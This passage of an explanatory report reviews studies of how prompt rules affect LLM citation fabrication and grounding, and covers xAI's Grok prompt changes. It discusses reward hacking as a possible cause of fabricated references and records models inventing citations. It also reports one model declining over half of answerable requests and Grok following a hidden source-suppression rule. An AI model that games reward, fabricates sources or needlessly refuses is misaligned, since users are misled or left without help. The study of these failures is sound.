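The citation request had opposite effects on the two groups of models. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Models | Question alone | Citation request | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 47.8 points is the difference between the two changes: 39.5 − (−8.3) = 47.8. This difference, which statisticians call an interaction, measures how much more the request raised fabrication in post-trained models than in base models. It doesn't mean that fabrication rose by 47.8 points in any model. Operators deploy post-trained models, so the 39.5-point rise matters more to them. That estimate depends on the statistical method, since the raw counts give a rise from 39.5% to 68.9%, or 29.4 points.

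The base models mostly ignored the request and cited nothing, so the fall among them isn't a sign of caution. The base version of OLMo 2 gave citations in only 5.3% of its answers across all four prompts, compared with 76.3% for the final version. Naboulsi later added three more models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which cites heavily. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt requested citations. With all 15 models, the interaction shrank to 41.5 points, but the rise among post-trained models barely changed, at 39.8 points.

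Part of that rise occurs because an answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one. If each citation independently had a 50% chance of being invented, an answer with two citations would have a 75% chance of containing at least one invented citation. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the interaction became much weaker but did not disappear.

The share of answers with a fabricated citation also varied widely with the kind of question. This table shows the raw shares for base and post-trained models combined.

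| Source | Question alone | Citation request | Length request | Permission to be unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| None exists | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

The citation request did more harm on questions with a well-known source, where it added 29 points, than on questions with none, where it added only 6. This may be because the request was for at least two citations. A model that remembers the right court case still has to produce a second reference, and it may invent one. If so, an operator who sets a minimum number of sources will get some invented references even on familiar subjects.

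### More citations or just longer answers?

A request for citations might lead to a longer answer, which has more room for references of every kind. The length request tested this explanation. Post-trained models fabricated at least one citation in 45.5% of answers under the length request and 73.8% under the citation request, a gap of 28.4 points.

Under Naboulsi's original plan, registered before the experiment, the gap is only 12.6 points (44.7% and 57.3%). The plan accepted every citation that the databases appeared to confirm, but when Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand, eight were fabricated. The model with web search then judged another 6,852, and the paper reports results with and without this correction. The correction widened the gap because answers to the citation request contained the most citations that the original plan had accepted without this check.

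The larger figure is probably closer to the truth, but it isn't exact. In the same manual check, 12 of the 60 citations that the judging model had called fabricated were not fabricated. Only Naboulsi labelled the samples. Both gaps are still far too large to be due to chance.

Asking for three paragraphs also raised the post-trained models' fabrication rate, by about 11 points compared with the question alone. On questions with no correct source, it led to more fabrication than asking for citations did. In an earlier pilot with one small Claude model, both requests increased fabrication, and the length request had the larger effect overall. The main experiment included no closed commercial models, so it's uncertain which request would do more harm in a typical product.

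### Permission to be unsure

Telling the models that "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation" reduced fabrication on all three kinds of question. On questions with no correct source, fabrication fell from 55.0% to 13.9%. But the models also cited much less. We can estimate roughly how many answers had citations and no known fabrication by subtracting the answers with a fabricated citation from all the answers with citations.

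| Prompt | Any citation | A fabricated citation | Citations, none fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 67.7% | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| Citation request | 66.6% | 52.2% | 14.4% |
| Length request | 70.2% | 37.4% | 32.8% |
| Permission to be unsure | 31.9% | 11.2% | 20.7% |

Allowing models to say they were unsure removed about two-thirds of the answers with fabricated citations, but also about two-fifths of the answers whose citations were all sound. For most operators this would be a good trade, because users can see when a reference is missing but not when one is invented.

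The citation request produced the most answers with a fabricated citation and the fewest with only sound ones. The comparison is slightly biased against it, because an answer with two citations counts as sound only if both are.

The permission prompt didn't also request citations, so Naboulsi's results don't show what happens when an operator demands references but allows the model to decline. The prompt's effect also varied widely between models. *AbstentionBench* (2025) offers some support for trying this kind of permission in a system prompt. When instructed to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Llama 3.1 8B declined more of the unanswerable questions without answering significantly fewer of the others. That test covered general questions, not references.

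An operator could also avoid asking for references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models questions without requesting references and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses. The models Naboulsi tested often cited without being asked, probably because the questions were about particular cases and papers. Naser concludes that asking for references causes models to invent them. This is true almost by definition, since a response without references can't contain invented ones, but such a response may still contain invented facts.

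### Is it reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal. If raters' preferences guide post-training, and raters don't look up sources but like answers that look well sourced, a model could earn high scores by citing references that don't exist.

Naboulsi showed that a careless rater would reward the post-trained models. A simple program that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number and format of citations, scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing detail. But nobody used this program to train the models, so the result shows only that such a reward is plausible.

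Naboulsi also made a more specific prediction, that reward hacking would make fabrication rise most steeply on questions with obscure sources, where a source exists and the incentive to invent one is strongest. If inability were the only cause of invention, a model that can't remember an obscure paper should behave much the same as one asked about a paper that doesn't exist. Fabrication on the obscure questions did rise, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training, but contrary to the prediction, it rose by a similar amount on questions with well-known sources.

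With 12 models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Using 15 models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

The timing of the rise is another difficulty for the theory. In the first stage of post-training, a model imitates example answers, with no rater to please. OLMo 2's fabrication rate rose from 3.3% to 34.1% in that stage, then to 49.4% after preference training. The two Llama models also had their largest increases in the first stage. Preference training may have made the problem worse, but most of it was already there.

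Instruction-following could explain the results at least as well. A model that has learned to follow instructions, but can't check whether a reference exists, will invent some when told to cite. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Both explanations predict that an operator who demands citations will get some invented ones.

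### Rules about dates and breadth

Operators often want more than just a reference, such as recent sources only. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested how such rules affect the references. Four models wrote about 144 research questions, each time with a list of references and without search, which produced 17,443 citations. There were five versions of the prompt:

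- the baseline, one paragraph with five references
- a date window, typically five years long and always ending in 2025
- a survey of the research, with eight references in three or four categories
- a non-disclosure rule, which told the model not to claim access to memorized training documents
- a combination of the date window, the survey and the non-disclosure rule

The table shows the share of references that an automatic check matched to a real publication.

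| Model | Baseline | Date window | Survey | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The date window did far more damage than any other single rule. Recent papers are hard to recall because other texts have had little time to mention them, and some appeared after the model's training data ended. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found a similar pattern when 13 models listed computer science references. The share that the researchers couldn't match to a real work rose from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025.

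Asking for more references wasn't always harmful. Claude did better on the survey than at baseline, perhaps because a broad topic let it choose papers it could recall accurately. Qwen did much worse. With the combination, about one in 200 of GPT-4o's references was confirmed, yet it still supplied an average of 7.4 per question.

### Why a correct format proves nothing

The models almost always obeyed the date rule, with no more than 2.7% of references falling outside the window in any test. But a reference can have a year in the right range, a plausible title, real researchers' names and a real journal, and still describe a paper that doesn't exist.

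In the *GHOSTCITE* test, Grok 4 followed the required format in 99% of its responses, but 80% of its references were invalid. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the format every time, and 22% of its references were invalid. Operators have to look references up to know whether they exist.

That is harder than it sounds, because databases are incomplete and models often get some of the details right. Zhao and colleagues compared each reference with the closest records in two databases and gave it a score:

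score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part is scored from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. A reference counted as "existing" if its overall score was at least 0.85, "fabricated" if it was below 0.60, and "unresolved" if it was in between. A reference with a real paper's title, year and journal but entirely wrong authors would score 0.80 and count as unresolved.

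Between 36% and 61% of the references from each model and prompt were unresolved. When Zhao and colleagues looked up 35 of these by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, and they couldn't tell whether the other 15 were real. The true share of fabricated references is therefore higher than the share labeled "fabricated".

In Naser's audit, 56.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's references counted as invented under a strict matching rule, but only 22.8% did under a looser one. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if their matching rules are similar. Naboulsi's rates also differ because they count answers rather than references.

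### What the non-disclosure rule changed

Of these rules, the non-disclosure rule is the most like an ordinary line in a company's system prompt. It has no obvious connection to whether references exist, and its effects were small. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Existing | Unresolved | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −3.2 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
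| GPT-4o | −6.0 | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1.2 | +4.4 | −3.2 |
| Average | −3.2 | +2.2 | +1.0 |

On average, the rule moved references out of the "existing" group, and about twice as many went into "unresolved" as into "fabricated". This would be bad for readers, who can quickly dismiss an obvious fake but may spend a long time looking for a reference that resembles several real papers.

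Zhao and colleagues say the rule shifts errors from "obviously wrong" to "hard to tell", but this claim is stronger than their figures support. Only Qwen had fewer fabricated references under the rule. For GPT-4o and Llama, fabricated references increased more than unresolved ones, and the drop in existing references for Claude and Qwen was small enough that it could be due to chance.

They attribute this to models more often leaving out the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, under this rule. Without a DOI, the check has to search by title and is less likely to find a definite match. Some references may therefore be just as real but harder to verify. A model might treat an exact identifier as evidence of memorized documents and omit it to comply. But Llama dropped DOIs most often, and its share of unresolved references fell slightly, so missing DOIs can't explain the whole pattern.

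Each rule had only one wording, and a different version of the non-disclosure rule might have had a different effect.

### How much newer models invent

Naboulsi tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and two small open ones. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to May 2026, also without search. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply the missing one.

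| Model | Real paper, working identifier | Fabricated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 18.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 49.0% | 40.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 10.2% | 52.1% |
| Ministral 3B | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.0% |

The remaining responses named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated, but the rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, the overall rate was 35.3%.

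Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate mainly because it declined more than half the requests, saying it couldn't supply reliable details. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Its overall rate of fabricated references was 8 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's, but its rate of verifiable ones was 43 points lower. This is a much worse trade-off than Naboulsi's models made when they were allowed to be unsure, and it suggests that Opus 4.8 often declined when it could have given a real paper.

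Finding a real paper also didn't guarantee a correct reference. GPT-5.5 got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all right in only 48.1% of its responses, and the best model, Opus 4.6, did so in 54.6%. The usual mistake was to name the right first author and invent the others. Topaz and colleagues didn't check whether the papers supported the passages, so even a correct reference could have been irrelevant.

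Some published papers contain invented references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found at least one fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the tools caused it.

Search ought to help, because a model can then copy the details of a paper instead of reconstructing them. There don't seem to be comparable figures for the newest models with search turned on. *GHOSTCITE* found no consistent improvement across its 13 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, when they were given search, but it turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so the result doesn't show the effect of search alone. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the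 time, even though they searched a database of cases before answering.

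## Asking for citations to retrieved documents

A model told to cite its sources has less reason to invent references when it has search results, but it can still leave claims uncited or cite pages that don't support them. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test of whether a rule prevents these errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, they added one sentence to the instructions of a working research system and compared the errors in its reports before and after.

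### One sentence in a research system's prompt

The system is AI-Q, which the chipmaker Nvidia publishes as open-source software. It searches the web and writes a long report with citations. In May 2026 it ranked first among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for such reports. Several agents share the work:

- A planner, running on GPT-5.2, drafts an outline.
- Research agents, running on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B, send queries to a search service. For each query, the service returns extracts from the top three pages and a short answer that it has written from them.
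- Each research agent writes a note with citations and attaches the extracts from the pages it cites.
- An orchestrator, also running on GPT-5.2, turns the notes into the final report.

A claim or its citation can go wrong at every step. To find out where, Hirsch and colleagues took sentences in the final reports that their citations didn't support, and looked for each claim in the material the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had passed on the claim and its citations correctly, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied them. They distinguished four faults:

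- hallucination, where the agent's material doesn't support the claim
- uncited input, where the material supports the claim but has no citation itself
- a missing citation, where the agent dropped the citation
- an incomplete citation, where the agent cited only some of the sources it needed

GPT-5 mini made these judgements. On a sample of 50 sentences, it chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time. The table shows the results for 20 questions.

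| Step | Output with a fault | Share of the final reports' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts from pages | 3.8% | none |
| Search service's answers | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Research agents' notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator made fewer mistakes than the research agents but accounted for most of the errors that reached the reader. The method somewhat exaggerates the orchestrator's share because it checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first fault it finds. If the orchestrator and a research agent both introduced errors into the same sentence, only the orchestrator's error is counted. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, and the rest were hallucinations.

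The team then added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." They put it directly after an existing instruction to give a best-effort analysis when searches return too little. That instruction had given the orchestrator some freedom to write without sources, and the new sentence limited that freedom.

In a separate test, they deleted the research agents' own text and gave the orchestrator only the attached extracts. Both versions and the original answered the same 50 questions.

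| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With the added sentence | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| Extracts only | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

The paper calls both improvements in recall substantial, but they are only slightly larger than the margins of error. The standard errors for recall are between 3.2 and 4.1 points, so a gain of five points could easily be due to chance if the versions are treated as separate samples. A question-by-question comparison might be more conclusive, but the paper doesn't report one. Hirsch and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because their diagnosis had suggested both changes.

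### Fewer missing citations, but as many hallucinations

After the change, missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation problems of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of hallucinations rose from 30% to 40%. These shares are hard to interpret because the total number of errors also fell. Multiplying them by the overall error rates gives a rough count of each type of error per 100 sentences that needed a citation.

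| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator: hallucination | 9 | 9 |
| Orchestrator: missing citation | 14 | 3 |
| Orchestrator: incomplete citation or uncited input | 7 | 11 |
| Errors from earlier agents | 5 | 7 |

The breakdown before the change comes from only 20 of the 50 questions, so differences of a few sentences mean little. The drop in missing citations is much larger than the other changes. The sentence seems to have made the orchestrator attach citations more often, though some citations didn't fully support their claims. There is no sign that it made the orchestrator hallucinate less.

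The study has no separate measure of coverage. An orchestrator could follow the new sentence by leaving out everything it couldn't cite, which would raise recall but make the report less informative. The unchanged quality score suggests that the reports didn't lose much information, but this score isn't a good guide to faithfulness. TrajectoryKit, another system in the study, had a quality score close to MS-Agent's, even though its citation recall was 7.1%, mostly because of hallucinations, and MS-Agent's was 28.5%.

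The new sentence also can't stop a false claim that already has a citation. In one run, the search service answered that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and other organizations, which wasn't in any of the retrieved pages. A research agent repeated the claim and attached the pages' URLs. The final report then cited real articles for a plan to put tracking data into shared databases. The articles didn't mention such a plan, but by the orchestrator's standards, the claim was backed by a citation.

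Giving the orchestrator only the extracts would have removed both the false answer and the note that repeated it. This may be why that version had the highest precision, although its lead over the version with the added sentence is also within the margin of error. Hirsch and colleagues didn't test the two changes together.

### Turning citation requests on and off

The sentence in AI-Q's prompt strengthened a system that already cited its sources. Other experiments compare answers with and without any request for citations, and some found that the request made the answers worse.

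*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can process text, images, audio and video. The models answered multiple-choice questions about short clips and explained their reasoning. In a second run, the prompt also included an instruction to cite the time span that supported each sentence, with 12.0 to 15.5 seconds as an example.

| Model and material | Accuracy without the request | Accuracy with the request |
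|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, video | 72.3% | 55.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, video | 77.0% | 75.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, audio | 76.3% | 70.7% |

Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on video fell 17 points when it was asked for citations, even though only 31% of its video answers contained a valid one. On audio, 120 of the model's answers included a time span, and 32 of these repeated the example from the prompt. The paper doesn't report accuracy with citations for every combination of model and material, so the average loss may be smaller than the reported losses.

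Yan and colleagues also directly tested the causal condition in the definition of citation faithfulness by checking whether the cited material had influenced the answers. They kept each answer fixed, replaced parts of the input with black frames, silence or blank text, and measured how much less probable the answer became. If the model had relied on a cited stretch of audio, hiding it should have lowered the answer's probability much more than hiding a random stretch would.

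They compared the citations with the parts of the input chosen by their own method, OmniTrace, which reads the model's attention instead of asking the model for sources. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model writes. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the audio that OmniTrace selected had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the same amount of cited audio. The ratio was 1.7 for documents, and there was no difference for video.

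OmniTrace's developers have an interest in this comparison, and they had chosen its settings using Qwen2.5-Omni. The advantage on audio was smaller for the other two models, about 1.5 times for MiniCPM-o and 1.2 times for Qwen3-Omni. On video and documents, MiniCPM-o's citations mattered more than OmniTrace's selections. A model's citations can therefore be a fairly good guide to what it used, depending on the model and the type of material.

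Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report that requiring structured citations often lowered accuracy. Their benchmark, described in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, asked models for answers with precise citations to moments in video and audio. They report that even strong models often hallucinated citations when their reasoning was correct.

Training a model on text with citations may also make its answers less correct. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on example answers with citation markers and another on the same answers without them. The copy trained with markers did worse on correctness, scoring 41.2%, 9.0% and 16.0% on the three question sets of a standard citation benchmark, though the paper's text doesn't state how much better the other copy did. Yu and colleagues suggest that the markers disrupt patterns the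 model learned earlier and draw its attention away from the content.

The paper uses this result to promote its own training method, which scored 48.8% and 10.7% on the first two question sets. On the third it scored 13.8%, lower than ordinary training with markers. The experiment changed the training data, not the prompt, so an instruction to cite might not have the same effect.

### A test in which citations seemed to help

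*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It had two small open models answer questions from supplied documents, either without citations or with one of three methods that called for a document number and an exact quotation after every claim. The simplest method only requested this format in the prompt. In another, software replaced inexact quotations with the closest passage from the document. In the strictest, software blocked any text that broke the format.

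| Questions | No citations | Request only | Repaired quotations | Enforced format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, factual | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| Biomedical, yes or no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| General, factual | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| Expert topics, summary | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

Scores for biomedical questions rose sharply, while those for summaries on expert topics hardly changed. Searching for a quotation may help a model find a short fact, which would explain why factual questions benefited more. But except on yes-or-no questions, the score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Copying phrases from the documents could raise this score without making the answer more accurate.

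The yes-or-no result is the most doubtful. Yeginbergen and colleagues say the score was high under a simple request because models left out the citations. This can't explain the improvement from 38.6 to 81.8, because the answers that scored 38.6 had no citations either. A model that always said "yes" would score 40 on this measure if two-thirds of the correct answers were "yes", so something may have gone wrong in the condition without citations. The researchers also have an interest in showing that citations help, since they developed the system that produces them.

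The citations were clearly biased toward the documents listed first. Each biomedical question came with five documents, but 81.8% of the citations were to the first two. An operator who sees a citation after every claim might assume that the model has taken all the documents into account, when it may have largely ignored the later ones.

### When the model chooses its citations

A model can choose a citation before it starts an answer, while it writes a claim, or after it has finished. Suppose a user asks when a museum opened, and one retrieved page gives the year as 1974. A model that chooses its evidence first selects the sentence containing the date and writes the answer from it. A model that cites while writing produces "The museum opened in 1974" and then adds a marker for the page. A model that cites afterwards finishes the answer, possibly from memory, and a separate step searches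 the pages for one that mentions 1974.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Human reviewers found that the evidence supported every claim in 69% of the answers with citations added during writing and 78% of those with citations added afterwards. They found citations that were invented or came from outside the correct set of sources in 41% of the first group and 37% of the second.

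The researchers also measured coverage, the share of known relevant sources that appear in the answer, and citation correctness, which combines precision and recall. With the most elaborate method of each type, citing afterwards had twice the coverage of citing while writing on general questions (75% against 37%) and twice the correctness (42% against 21%). When the task was to check factual claims, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while citing afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage.

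But the elaborate methods differ in much more than timing. Saxena and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also testing a simpler version of each, in which the model received retrieved passages and had no special checking steps.

| Task | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
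| Long documents | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| Scientific papers | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| Checking claims | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing afterwards still had better coverage on all four tasks, but its citations were less correct on three of them. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses such as medicine and law, but these figures make that advice less convincing, at least where a wrong citation is worse than a missing one. The claim-checking task also gave citing afterwards an advantage, because that method received a finished statement to cite while the other had to write the statement too.

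None of these measures shows whether the model used its sources, which depends heavily on the order of work. If a model writes an answer from memory and looks for citations afterwards, the sources can't have influenced what it wrote, and even a perfect match is a post-rationalization. If the later step can reject claims, however, the sources help determine which claims stay in, even though they may not have supplied them. The elaborate method for citing afterwards works this way. Yu and colleagues describe it as looking for support for each sentence and rewriting the answer until every sentence has some.

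A model that cites documents as it writes can base its claims on them, but it may not. It usually puts the citation at the end of the sentence, after it has written the claim, perhaps from memory.

Choosing evidence first gives the best assurance, especially if software hides everything except the chosen passages while the model writes. But it requires several steps, which take time and can go wrong. When Yu and colleagues tested such a method on Llama 3 8B, it averaged 23.6 for citations and 10.9 for correctness, while a prompt that simply asked for citations averaged 35.3 and 22.1. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and a larger model might handle the extra steps better.

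### Questions that need several sources

Citations are hardest to get right when an answer depends on several documents, as in the question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on such questions and on simpler ones. They counted only correct answers, so a wrong answer couldn't lower the citation score. The table shows the share of the necessary documents that each model cited, and the result for a search program that used the question and the correct answer to look for matching documents.

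| Model or program | Answer in one document | Answer from a chain of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% |
| Search program | 99.4% | 70.4% |

Llama cited almost perfectly when one document contained the answer, but it missed nearly half of the necessary documents when it had to combine several. The search program had a similar problem. A document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital doesn't look much like an answer about the date of a coup, so matching by similarity tends to miss it. A rule that requires a citation for every sentence wouldn't fix this, because a sentence that cites only one of its two necessary sources already satisfies the rule.

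### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama 3.1 8B to see what triggers a citation. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it either a document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one that it was not supposed to cite. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from a run with one kind of document into a run with the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence.

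They found that the decision to cite relied heavily on matching names. The word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both runs, but copying the model's internal state at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to have marked the word as one that also appeared in the document. Many components contributed to the decision, but disrupting one of them removed over 60% of the citation behaviour.

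The model's internal state at the answer itself ("Kampala") was not among the most decisive influences on its citations, although it should have mattered most if citations depended on how the model had worked out its answer. Van Dort and Heuss also found that they could adjust citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant components restored over 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, and weakening them removed nine of 13 unnecessary ones. These results suggest that answering and citing are at least partly separate processes.

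A model that relies on matching names could cite the wrong document as confidently as the right one. Wallat and colleagues describe a case in which a model can already answer a question without the documents, and cites one only because it contains the same word as the answer, even though it doesn't support the claim. Llama might do something similar with a document about Uganda's coffee exports. Van Dort and Heuss don't seem to have tested this, since their irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts about other subjects.

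The evidence comes from one small model, and most of it from questions with a single document. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't rule out that answering and citing share important components. When they strengthened the citation components on questions that required several documents, the share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, which suggests that answering and citing aren't entirely separate.

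### How far a citation rule improves grounding

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared an ordinary model with three search agents that had been trained from it in this way. The agents attached citations after the fact about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. A model can earn the reward by remembering the answer, so the training gives it no particular reason to use the documents it cites.

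A citation rule has the same weakness, because a model can obey it by adding a marker to a claim it would have made anyway. The AI-Q result is consistent with this. The added sentence probably made about five more sentences in every 100 fully checkable, which helps readers, but the orchestrator produced about as many hallucinations as before. None of these studies measured citation faithfulness both with and without a citation rule, so there is no good evidence that such a rule makes a model rely more on its sources.

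Operators who want better grounding will probably achieve more by changing the model's source material, for example by giving it original extracts instead of another model's notes.

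## Rules that forbid sources or citations

An operator can also tell a model to ignore some of its sources. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI briefly gave its chatbot Grok such a rule, and users found it within days.

### Grok's rule to ignore certain sources

Grok 3 had a "Think" setting that displayed the model's reasoning. When users turned it on and asked who the biggest spreader of misinformation was, the reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk (TechCrunch, 2025). TechCrunch saw the same behaviour once, but by 23 February Grok was naming Trump again.

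VentureBeat reports that an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the rule, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to a post reproduced by Latin Times, the rule was in the part of the prompt that handles search results. The rule was about sources, whereas Grok's reasoning described a ban on naming Musk and Trump. The difference hardly matters for this question, because a model that discards every page linking the two men to misinformation has none left to support naming them.

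Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He also said that Musk wasn't involved. He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said that xAI reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025). Outsiders can't check this account, but even if it is accurate, one employee was able to change which sources a public product used without review.

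Citation recall and precision would not have revealed the problem, because an answer based only on the remaining pages could cite them all correctly.

Some rules against using sources are sensible. For example, the operator of a medical product might exclude personal blogs, whatever they conclude. xAI's rule instead excluded pages because of their conclusion, which settled part of the answer before the search began.

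Users found the rule partly because Grok displayed its reasoning. If the reasoning had been hidden, an answer without the two names would have looked complete.

### Published prompts and a warning about the media

Babuschkin said in February that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. The company began publishing them on GitHub in May 2025, after another change it called "unauthorized" made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* notes that few other major AI companies published theirs, with Anthropic as the main exception.

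The next change was much easier to follow because xAI published the prompts. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that new lines appeared in the public prompts at 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. One told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. A July report by Fortune (2025) adds that Grok had to be able to substantiate those claims. The version from two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. xAI may also have made changes that it didn't publish.

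The July rule was milder than the February one because Grok could still use media reports. Read literally, it applied only to opinions, not to facts such as an article's count of arrests. But Grok still had to classify statements as subjective or not, and assuming that all media opinions are biased doesn't help it identify which ones are, or in which direction.

PolitiFact describes hate speech from Grok soon after the update. This isn't good evidence about the media rule, because xAI changed several lines at once. The line allowing Grok to be politically incorrect seems a more likely cause, and xAI later removed it from Grok 3's prompt.

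The New York Times ran a test that was closer to an experiment. The Decoder reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" with the 16 May prompt, but made a definite claim with the July prompt. The newspaper concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. The test is good evidence that the prompts changed the answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the line about the media.

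In the prompt for Grok 4, released that same month, xAI asked for sources representing all parties on contentious topics and still warned of media bias. According to The Decoder, the official prompt had no instruction to consult Musk's opinions, yet Grok's reasoning on immigration included a search for them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt again to stop this. A model can therefore choose its sources badly without being instructed to, and an operator who wants to detect this has to check the model's searches as well as its prompt.

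### Don't use it, don't name it, don't quote it

A rule against sources can mean at least three things: the model must ignore a source, use it without naming it, or name it without quoting it. In an invented example, a user asks whether a bridge is safe. A county inspection report from March says that two of the bridge's 14 cables "have lost strength and should be replaced within a year". The bridge operator's website says the bridge is safe.

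| Rule | Possible answer | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | The county's March report says that two of the 14 cables "have lost strength and should be replaced within a year". The company that runs the bridge says it is safe. | |
| Don't use the county's report | The company that runs the bridge says it is safe. | The finding |
| Don't name sources | Two of the 14 cables have lost strength and should be replaced within a year, but the bridge is safe. | Who made each claim |
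| Don't quote sources | The county's March report found two weak cables that need replacing soon. The company that runs the bridge says it is safe. | The exact wording |

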